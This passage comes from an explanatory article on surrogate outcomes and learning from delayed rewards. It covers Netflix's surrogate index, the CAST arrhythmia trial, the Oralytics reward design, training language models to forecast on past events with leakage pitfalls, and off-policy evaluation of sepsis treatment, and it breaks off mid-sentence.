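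Viewing time can even move in the opposite direction from retention. Suppose a new design makes half of subscribers watch two more hours a week, while their retention stays at 99%. The other half watch half an hour less, and their retention falls from 70% to 66%. Average viewing rises by 45 minutes, but overall retention falls from 84.5% to 82.5%.

A company with many past experiments can study how retention changed when an experiment changed viewing, instead of comparing people who already watched different amounts. But most experiments have small effects, so chance differences between groups can still bias the comparison. A group that happens to contain more people with free time will have both higher viewing and higher retention. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this by randomly splitting each group and measuring early behavior in one part and later outcomes in another, so that chance differences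 in the two measurements are unrelated.

Netflix has adopted a measure built from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company compared the new measure with its existing one on 123 old tests and has since computed the new one for 257 tests.

### Netflix's check on 200 experiments

Netflix has also tested how often a simple surrogate index leads to the same decision as a longer experiment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 1,098 versions of the company's personalization algorithms. They predicted each user's average outcome over 63 days from the same measure on the first 14 days:

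predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the user's result on day 1, and so on. The weights β came either from the same users before the test or from another test of a similar product.

The early prediction and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But most versions had no clear effect, so a rule that always reported no effect would have agreed with the full measurement about 79% of the time. The paper also reports no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions with the early prediction and 79% with the full measurement, which is slightly inconsistent with the 95% figure because it would allow agreement of at most 92.5%.

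Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit over 63 days. Using the index, Netflix would have launched 65% of the versions it would have approved using the full measurement, and none that the full measurement showed to be significantly harmful.

Missing 35% of the good versions may be acceptable if shorter tests let Netflix run enough additional tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the company would need to run about 53% more tests, at two weeks each, to get the same total gain, while the shorter cycle could raise testing capacity by up to 300%. This assumes that Netflix has enough good ideas to test, and that the extra tests cost little and are as likely to succeed as the others.

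The test was also fairly easy because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, which gave the index data from 22% of the period it was predicting. The result shows that two weeks of data can often replace two months of data, but it doesn't establish whether they can replace a year's.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, lists cases where such an index may work poorly, including rare purchases such as travel bookings, new products, radical changes to existing products, and platforms that can raise revenue now in ways that reduce engagement. An early measure can also work on average but fail for some groups of users. *PROXIMA* (2026) is meant to detect such failures.

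### A heart drug that improved the wrong measure

Medicine has a well-known example of a stand-in outcome that failed. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats save lives. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

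NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial in 1989 because of the excess deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on the drugs were alive one year after randomization, compared with 95% on placebo.

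The drugs reduced extra heartbeats but increased deaths, so they must have affected survival in some way that the number of extra beats did not capture, which violates Prentice's condition. A surrogate index based on untreated patients would probably have predicted fewer deaths, since patients with fewer extra beats tended to live longer. More records of untreated patients would not have fixed the prediction, because they contained no information about the drugs' other effects.

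Netflix could check its index against many past changes of the same kind, but doctors needed CAST to check their early measure. The same caution applies to any early measure of a new treatment, including cancer detection in a screening trial.

### When the treatment continues

A surrogate index can also fail when the treatment continues after the early measurement. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) points out that the index predicts long-term outcomes from records of people who never had the new treatment. It therefore estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that stops at the early measurement.

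Suppose a streaming service starts sending daily reminders, and each week of reminders reduces viewing by 1%. After two weeks, viewing is down by 2%. An index that assumes this loss will persist but not grow will predict a 2% loss after six months. But the reminders continue, so the actual loss is about 23%.

Tran and colleagues instead use the experiment to learn how treated people change from one period to the next, then project those changes forward. Their method can capture effects that build up if the same pattern of change continues. It would still miss a reaction that begins only in the third month.

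The problem matters especially for learned policies, which keep choosing new actions. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proposes a weaker condition than standard surrogacy for comparing a new policy with an old one: given the same early history, both must lead to the same average future reward. For example, a new drug may help more patients in the first five days, but patients who have improved by then may do equally well if they continue on either drug. Standard surrogacy would require them to do equally well even if treatment stopped.

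In simulations of HIV and sepsis care, Nam and colleagues could predict from only the first 10% of the treatment period whether a new policy would beat the old one. The predictions remained useful even when the method's assumption might not have held exactly, but they would fail if two policies led to the same early history and differed only at the end.

### Adding a cost for delayed harm

Sometimes getting the result designers want now makes it harder to get later. Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, can send a message before each of two daily brushing times. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) expected a message to help at that moment, or at least do no harm. But too many messages could annoy people or lead them to ignore the app.

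A full reinforcement learning method could learn these later effects, but the planned trial had only about 72 people, each taking part for 70 days. Trella and colleagues chose a simpler algorithm that considers only the immediate reward, and changed the reward to include an estimate of later harm:

reward = brushing quality − cost

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cost is zero if the app sends no message. If it sends one, the cost has two parts:

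- ξ₁, if the person's recent brushing quality averages more than 111 seconds and the app has sent messages at more than about 50% of recent opportunities.
- ξ₂, if the app has sent messages at more than about 80% of recent opportunities, however well the person brushes.

The averages cover the last 14 brushing times and give more weight to recent ones. Suppose ξ₁ is 20 and ξ₂ is 40, and a message would add 10 seconds of brushing. For someone who brushes well and has received messages 60% of the time, another message has a net value of 10 − 20 = −10, so the app should not send it. For someone who brushes poorly, the same message carries no penalty and is worth sending.

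In standard reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation compares an action's immediate gain with its effect on future rewards. The cost in Oralytics is a rough substitute for that future effect. Trella and colleagues use it only for learning and judge the app by actual brushing quality, because changing the cost could otherwise make the app look better without improving anyone's brushing.

The team could not use the earlier brushing data to check whether the assumed harm was realistic, because nobody in those studies had received messages. Experts set the thresholds, and the team chose the size of the penalties using simulated users. If people tolerate messages better than the experts assumed, the app will send too few. Spotify regularly checks its early estimates against complete results as they arrive, but the Oralytics algorithm has no automatic way to correct its penalties.

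### Deciding when to pay for the true outcome

An early measure can also help decide which later outcomes are worth measuring. For example, a health app may record physical activity automatically, but assessing a person's health may require an expensive examination. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) developed a method for using the early measure to decide whether to pay to measure the true outcome.

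The probability of paying depends on two things. One is whether the result could help choose between competing policies. If they would all take the same action for this person, the result can't help. The other is how uncertain the true outcome remains after the early measure. In its basic form, the method makes the probability proportional to

relevance to the decision × remaining uncertainty

Measuring only some outcomes could bias the results, so Lee and Kosorok use a correction. Let h be the prediction from the early measure, Y the true outcome and ρ the probability of measuring it. The learner uses

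h + (Y − h) / ρ if it measures the outcome, and h otherwise

Suppose the prediction is 0.6, the true outcome is 0.8, and the probability of measurement is 0.25. The learner receives 0.6 + 0.2 / 0.25, or 1.4, a quarter of the time and 0.6 the rest of the time. The average is 0.8, the true outcome. The same correction works for any prediction, so the early measure doesn't have to satisfy Prentice's condition. But when the prediction is bad and measurements are rare, the learner's data is very noisy.

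An early measure can be valuable even if it doesn't show which action is better. In one of Lee and Kosorok's examples, it shows only whether the true outcome will be informative. If the true outcome is informative in one case out of 100, a learner that must decide whether to pay for it before seeing the early measure needs about 100 paid measurements on average to get one useful result. A learner that sees the early measure first can wait for an informative case and pay for only that measurement.

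In simulations, using both relevance and uncertainty led to smaller losses than using either alone. Lee and Kosorok also tested the method on KuaiRec, a dataset of people's reactions to videos. There, the method's advantage over using relevance alone first grew with the measurement budget and then shrank, because careful choices matter less when the budget is large.

The method reduces the number of expensive measurements but assumes that each result arrives before the next decision. If the examination takes place two months later, the learner must still decide how to treat everyone else before the result arrives.

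## Forecasting: training on events that have already happened

Nobody can score a forecast about next year until next year. To train a language model to forecast, developers therefore use questions whose answers are already known and a model whose training text ends before those answers came out.

Old records suit this task unusually well because a forecast normally doesn't change the event. Spotify's records show how people responded to the podcasts they tried, but not how they would have responded to others. But a developer can use an election result to score any forecast that anyone could have made beforehand. The developer can take a question from 2024, have a new model answer it, and score the answer exactly, even if nobody gave that answer at the time. The hard part is making sure that the model has no access to the result.

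### Scoring a probability

To make a training example, a developer picks a date, collects news published before it, and asks the model how likely some later event is. The event must also come after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here, p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Training uses the negative of the score as the reward.

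If the event's true probability is q, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30, so giving the true probability earns the best (lowest) score. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability can't average below 0.21 on questions like this one, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how hard the questions were.

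A single result can push the model the wrong way. If a candidate wins, a forecast of 1 scores better than 0.7, so training moves the model toward certainty even if 0.7 was the better estimate. These errors cancel out only over many questions, and only if the training method preserves the size of large penalties. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found that standard GRPO shrinks them because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

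For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 0.9 in one attempt and 1 in another. If the event happens, the overconfident answer scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the overconfident answer scores worse by 0.19. Over ten such events, the answer of 0.9 has the better total score. But with two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation makes every advantage either 1 or −1, so training rewards the overconfident answer nine times out of ten and penalizes it by the same amount the tenth time.

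With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and the model gave some unlikely events a probability of exactly zero. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both problems.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that training on the Brier score, which in theory should reward calibration, can make it worse in practice. Calibration also isn't enough by itself. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal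 a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which cardinals are more likely to be chosen.

Some developers instead use the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. This penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, which is a problem when some of the recorded answers are wrong. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, if 5% of the answers are wrong, a forecaster gets a better logarithmic score by keeping its forecasts between 9% and 91%, even when its own estimates are more extreme.

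### Results from resolved questions

Turtel and colleagues took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and generated another 100,000 automatically from sources such as news articles. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these questions, giving it headlines from before each forecast date. The model saw each question once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

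| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax, a related method that also avoids the division, closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the ReMax forecasts made $52 on $433 of bets, and o1 made $39. Almost all of the ReMax profit came from questions where the market was uncertain. The untrained model also made money, though, so making a profit in this simulation was not hard.

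Yes-or-no questions give a noisy reward, because bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used open-ended questions instead, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. A language model wrote 744,963 questions from 248,321 news articles, and several filters cut the number of questions to 52,183.

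The model gives an answer and a probability, q, that the answer is right. Its reward has two parts:

- 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

The second part rewards honest probabilities, but it gives the model little reason to guess on hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it reports 10%, the second part averages only 0.01, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. Adding the first part raises the average to 0.11. A model trained on the second part alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on both.

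Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from different news outlets. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with 15 times as many parameters, although some larger models gave the right answer more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B did much better than the 8-billion-parameter model.

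Studies from 2026 report gains from fewer questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions. Its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a model seven times larger. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro.

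*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 2,100 questions to do its own searching. The model scored 0.254 (lower is better), narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so these results are weak evidence that either model could forecast those questions.

### How the answers leak in

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which a test on past events can give away the answers.

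Search is the most obvious way for later information to leak into a forecast. A developer can restrict a search engine to pages from before the forecast date, but websites update old pages without changing the date. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page, dated January 14, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "wuhan" restricted to the period before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

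Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines, and left out anything published in the month before the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) let models look up old revisions of Wikipedia pages. These methods prevent most leaks from updated pages, but they also give the model less information than a live forecaster would have.

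The model's own training text can also reveal outcomes. Stated knowledge cutoffs are approximate, and later training stages may use newer data. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. It might have inferred the date from earlier news about the plans, but they still recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The release date is a safer limit, because the weights usually don't change afterward.

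Sometimes a forecaster can infer the answer from the fact that the question is in the test. Suppose a test from 2024 includes the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Nobody could confirm a "no" until 2036, so the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw. Test designers can avoid it by including only questions whose deadline has passed, as Turtel and colleagues did for their Polymarket test.

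Questions written from news articles have a related problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Few people would think to ask this unless it had happened, so a model can learn that the answer to oddly specific questions is usually yes. To measure such shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one dataset of news questions with four possible answers. It got up to 80% right without any news to read, compared with 25% for guessing.

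Leaks can also harm training. In Chandak and colleagues' data, more than 40% of the questions that passed the first filters contained the answer in their own text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once they removed the leaks. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

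### When training reveals the test

Training on past events creates a further leak, because the model learns about the world from each answer. If it learns who won an election and then practices on a question about the primaries, the election result reveals part of the answer. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model has always just learned the outcomes of the preceding events, so it never practices forecasting the election from a point before the primaries.

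Chandak and colleagues made five passes through their training questions and found no notable difference between date order and random order. Turtel and colleagues found that repeated passes caused severe overfitting. The studies used different questions, models and training methods, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

The test period must also come after everything the model learned in training. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. A training question from November 2025 would come with research from that month, which could reveal how events in the spring had turned out. The post doesn't report results for a version trained only on earlier questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from such information.

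*Future-as-Label* has a smaller overlap. The last training forecasts date from January 30, 2025, and the first test forecasts from February 1. But some training questions took weeks to resolve, so the model may have learned about events in February before being tested on them. In the 2025 study, every test forecast came after the last training question had resolved.

### Why newer models leave less to test

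A later knowledge cutoff leaves less history between the cutoff and today. Suppose a developer allows a three-month gap after the stated cutoff, and every question must start and finish in the time that remains. The table compares two models on this basis, with each month counted as 30 days.

| | Cutoff 12 months ago | Cutoff 5 months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Usable period | 270 days | 60 days |
| Start dates for one-week questions | 263 | 53 |
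| Start dates for 90-day questions | 180 | None |

The usable period shrinks by 78%, and no long questions remain. If the developer also needs separate periods for training and testing, the older model's 270 days become two periods of 135 days, each with only 45 possible start dates for a 90-day question.

Paleka and colleagues found that this period was getting shorter because companies were releasing models sooner after their cutoffs and replacing them faster. They warn that success on questions that resolve quickly may not carry over to questions that take longer to resolve. If companies began updating their models' knowledge continuously, testing on past events might become impossible.

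### Why a thousand questions are not a thousand tests

Writing more questions about the same few months helps less than it seems to, because one surprise can decide many of them. An unexpected election result affects questions about trade, immigration, court appointments and share prices. If the scores on any two questions from the same month have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

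n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand questions are worth 91. Ten thousand are worth 99, so the extra nine thousand add almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.05, a thousand are worth 20. Spreading the questions over more time is far more effective. If the months are independent of each other, 84 questions from each of twelve months are worth about 550, even though the total is still roughly a thousand.

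Correlation between questions can make small differences between models less certain. Turtel and colleagues' ReMax forecasts beat o1 by 0.011, which was just statistically significant if the 1,265 questions were independent. If the differences between the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.01 across questions, the uncertainty would be 3.7 times as large and the result would no longer be significant. The paper doesn't report the actual correlation.

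Correlated questions also reward overconfidence. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin flip decides whether a long series of other coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster gives each coin in the series a 50% chance of heads and has an average logarithmic score of −0.69. A forecaster who bets on the hidden flip scores −0.64 if the bet is right and −0.87 if it's wrong. Betting gives a worse score on average, but when some forecasters bet each way, at least one will always beat the honest forecaster. A developer who picks the top scorer from a single period may therefore choose a forecaster who was overconfident and lucky. Testing over several separate periods makes this less likely.

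### Models trained only on old text

One way to get more history for testing is to train a model only on older text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a model trained only on text from 1999 or earlier, which leaves more than two decades of later events to test it on. That period includes several recessions and presidential elections, so the correlation between questions matters less.

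Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows about later events is unreliable. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites studies of stock prediction in which models given such instructions still seemed to use later knowledge, an error known as look-ahead bias. Removing names and other identifying details helps, but it can also remove information the model needs.

*NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. The text starts in 1976 to avoid confusing the language of different periods. For example, "running a program" meant organizing an event in the early 1900s, and later came to mean executing computer code.

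The size of the look-ahead bias seems to depend on the model. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a series of models on only the text available at each date and used them to predict the next day's stock returns from news. One did about as well as leading models trained without this limit, so they concluded that the bias was modest. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared versions of the same models trained with and without later text. The later text significantly improved the apparent performance of two model families, but not that of ChronoGPT, which comes from He and colleagues' series and predicted poorly in general. A weak model may retain too little of the later text for the bias to show.

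*DatedGPT* also checks a model's cutoff by measuring how well the model predicts text from each year. For a model with a 2020 cutoff, text became steadily harder to predict after that year, as expected.

The drawback is that each cutoff needs a new model, and an earlier cutoff leaves less text to train on, which makes the model weaker. Developers can test a model with a 1999 cutoff on decades of events, but the results may not apply to the much stronger models people use.

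### Live tests

Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes most of these leaks. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The difference was far from statistically significant, and a real gap of about six points in either direction would also fit the data. The bots have clearly improved, though, since they trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

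*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, in late August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems.

Another live test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

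A live test can't stop a system from copying other people's forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from betting and forecasting sites, and systems receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the market price, so that it gets no credit for repeating it.

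In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches before they were played. The models differed more in their calibration and betting than in which results they predicted. Still, this was one tournament, and a single strong team can affect seven or eight matches.

These live results are strong evidence that AI can forecast well, but weaker evidence that training on past events helps. Mantic's system beat most of the professional forecasters in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup before the company had trained any model specifically for forecasting. The system used a standard model with a good system for finding information.

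### Training one day at a time

Developers can also train on live questions if the answers arrive quickly. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model 500 questions at 8 p.m. about events due to be settled the next day. The system stores the model's searches and forecasts, looks up the results at 8:30 the following evening, and then updates the weights. By then the model has answered the next 500 questions, so each update uses forecasts made before the previous update.

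The team trained three small models for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. But on average, 35.65% of the results weren't available at the scheduled time, so the system discarded those questions. The remaining questions may be unrepresentative, as can happen when coding attempts run out of time. Checking again a few days later would recover some of the missing results.

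FutureWorld produces about 320 usable questions a day, so it would need more than five months to collect as many as Chandak and colleagues generated from old news. Those questions would also all be about the next day. If they were about the next year, the first update would have to wait a year.

The market price can stand in for the result before the result is known. A developer could reward a forecast made today for being close to next week's price, even if the event is years away. But prices can reflect thin trading, herd behavior and participants' mistakes, as Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, and a model trained to match prices would learn these distortions too.

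### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors show up at once, without any outcome. If a model gives a 60% chance that a law will pass by 2028 and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong. Someone who bet at those odds would pay $1.20 for two tickets, only one of which could pay out $1, and would lose 20 cents whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses guaranteed losses like this one to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. Other checks use rules such as

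P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If a model gives a 50% chance of a recession and a 40% chance that the government falls if there is one, it should give a 20% chance of both.

The same paper describes a program that adjusts a model's forecasts to remove such contradictions. Chandak and colleagues used the checks to test their trained model on questions that run as late as 2028. Guaranteed losses fell by 15% overall in the detailed results, although the main text gives a figure of 44%. The model became much more consistent about whether two events would both happen, but 46% worse on the simple check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

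Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A model that gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day in the Sahara passes the first check. A model that picks one possible future and gives every event in it a probability of 100%, and every other event 0%, never breaks the rules for combining events, but it can be wrong about nearly everything. Training on consistency alone could therefore produce the same overconfidence as betting on the hidden coin. The checks help find errors in long-range forecasts, but testing whether the probabilities match the world requires outcomes.

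### Actions nobody took

Training on past events works as long as the forecast has no effect on them. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of an outbreak, a health agency responds with a vaccination campaign, and no outbreak occurs. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is terrible, even though it may have been accurate and useful. Old records can't show how people would have responded to a forecast that nobody made at the time.

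Questions about the effect of a decision are hard for a similar reason. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. One example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. If a model gives a 20% chance of a crash after a Democratic victory and 10% otherwise, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. After the election, only one of the forecasts can be scored. Adding past elections helps only partly, because the state of the economy influences both who wins and what the market does next.

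This limit applies even to searching for information. In a replay, an agent can read a saved article, but it can't call a factory to ask whether production has stopped, because there is no record of what the answer would have been. Hospital records have the same gap, since they show what happened after the treatment doctors chose but not what would have happened after another.

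## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Hospital records don't show how a patient would have done under a different treatment. Doctors also chose treatments for reasons that often affected the patient's chances. Both problems arise in sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within days. Doctors treat the falling blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when, so similar patients get different treatments, which a learning program can compare.

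### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described a program that learned doses of both treatments from 17,083 intensive-care admissions. The records came from a public database of Boston patients treated between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). The program learned in four steps:

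1. It divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour blocks, with 48 variables such as heart rate, laboratory results and age.
2. It grouped similar blocks into 750 patient states.
3. It sorted the doses in each block into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, including none, which gives 25 combinations.
4. It counted how often each combination led from one state to another, and ultimately to survival or death.

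The reward was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 otherwise. No reward came before that, so the program had to work backwards from the outcome. Leaving out any discount for delay, it used

value of a dose = Σ P(next state | state, dose) × value of the next state

Suppose one dose has a 70% chance of leading to a state worth 80 and a 30% chance of leading to a state worth 20. The value of that dose is 62. If another dose leads to each state half the time, its value is 50, so the program chooses the first. It repeats this for every state until its choices stop changing.

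Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the program with different groupings of states and picked one using patients they had held back. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units, where they had to use survival to hospital discharge instead of 90-day survival. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the program's. Without discounting, these would correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. They note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis deaths, so such a large gain from changing the doses of existing treatments would be extraordinary.

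The program favored less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the second database received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under its recommendations. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. But this doesn't show that following the program would save lives, because doctors may give unusual doses to patients who are unusually ill.

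### When the records include severity

Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, half of them severely ill and half moderately ill. A vasopressor lowers the death rate in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Moderately ill | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
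| All | 170 of 500 (34%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |

Confounding makes the drug look harmful in the bottom row. A learner with data on who was severely ill can compare patients within each severity group and then average the results across groups. The death rate would be 25% if everyone were treated and 32.5% if no one were.

Importance weighting gives the same answer. A moderately ill patient had a 20% chance of getting the drug, so each one who got it counts as five patients. A severely ill patient had an 80% chance, so each one who got it counts as 1.25. The 10 deaths among treated moderately ill patients become 50, and the 160 among treated severely ill patients become 200, for a total of 250 per 1,000.

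With dozens of measurements instead of two groups, statisticians usually need a model to predict outcomes or estimate the chance of treatment. Doubly robust methods use both models, correcting the predicted outcomes with weighted prediction errors. With enough data, the result is right if either model is right.

### When the reason for treatment is missing

If nobody recorded severity, only the bottom row of the table remains. The same row would appear if doctors had tossed a coin to decide whom to treat and the drug had raised the death rate from 22% to 34%, so the learner cannot distinguish the two cases.

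The AI Clinician's 48 variables cover much of a patient's condition, but doctors also rely on what they see at the bedside and what patients tell them. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) points out that hospitals seldom store this information as data. The program also had some laboratory results before the doctors could have seen them, which is a form of leakage.

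A drug can also look better than it is when the records omit doctors' reasons for withholding it. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, trained a policy that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them to such patients only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Some families had agreed with the doctors to stop aggressive treatment, but the data did not include those decisions. Suppose 40 of 100 patients close to death have such an agreement, get no vasopressor and die. The other 60 get the drug, and 30 of them die. The death rate in the records would be 100% without the drug and 50% with it, even if the drug had no effect.

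Namkoong and colleagues show how quickly a small hidden influence grows over repeated decisions. They limit the influence with a number, Γ, which is the most that a hidden factor can multiply the odds that a patient gets a treatment. In their simplest example, half the patients have a hidden trait. Those patients do well and the others do badly, whatever the doctors do. If Γ is 2, doctors might give a drug to 59% of patients with the trait and 41% of those without it.

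After one decision, 59% of treated patients have the trait. After ten, patients who got the drug every time are 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to have the trait as not, so 97% of them do well, compared with 3% of those who never got it. The drug does nothing, but an evaluation that ignores the trait would make it look extremely effective.

Researchers can still set useful limits on a policy's estimated results if a hidden factor affects only one decision. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, an undiagnosed heart condition might delay antibiotics on arrival. They assume the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Their method calculates the best and worst results a policy could have for a given Γ. In a simulation with a true Γ of 5, they could conclude that starting antibiotics was better than not starting them for any Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler method could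 support that conclusion only up to 1.75.

This method doesn't solve the problem for the AI Clinician, because the doctors in its training data adjusted fluids and vasopressors repeatedly, and any of those decisions could have depended on something missing from the records.

### Scoring a policy that no doctor followed

Estimating how a new policy would perform from records of another one is called off-policy evaluation. The importance weights are the same ones that language-model developers use to learn from old answers. Let b(a | s) be the probability that doctors chose treatment a for a patient in state s, and π(a | s) the probability under the new policy. For a single decision, the average outcome under the new policy is

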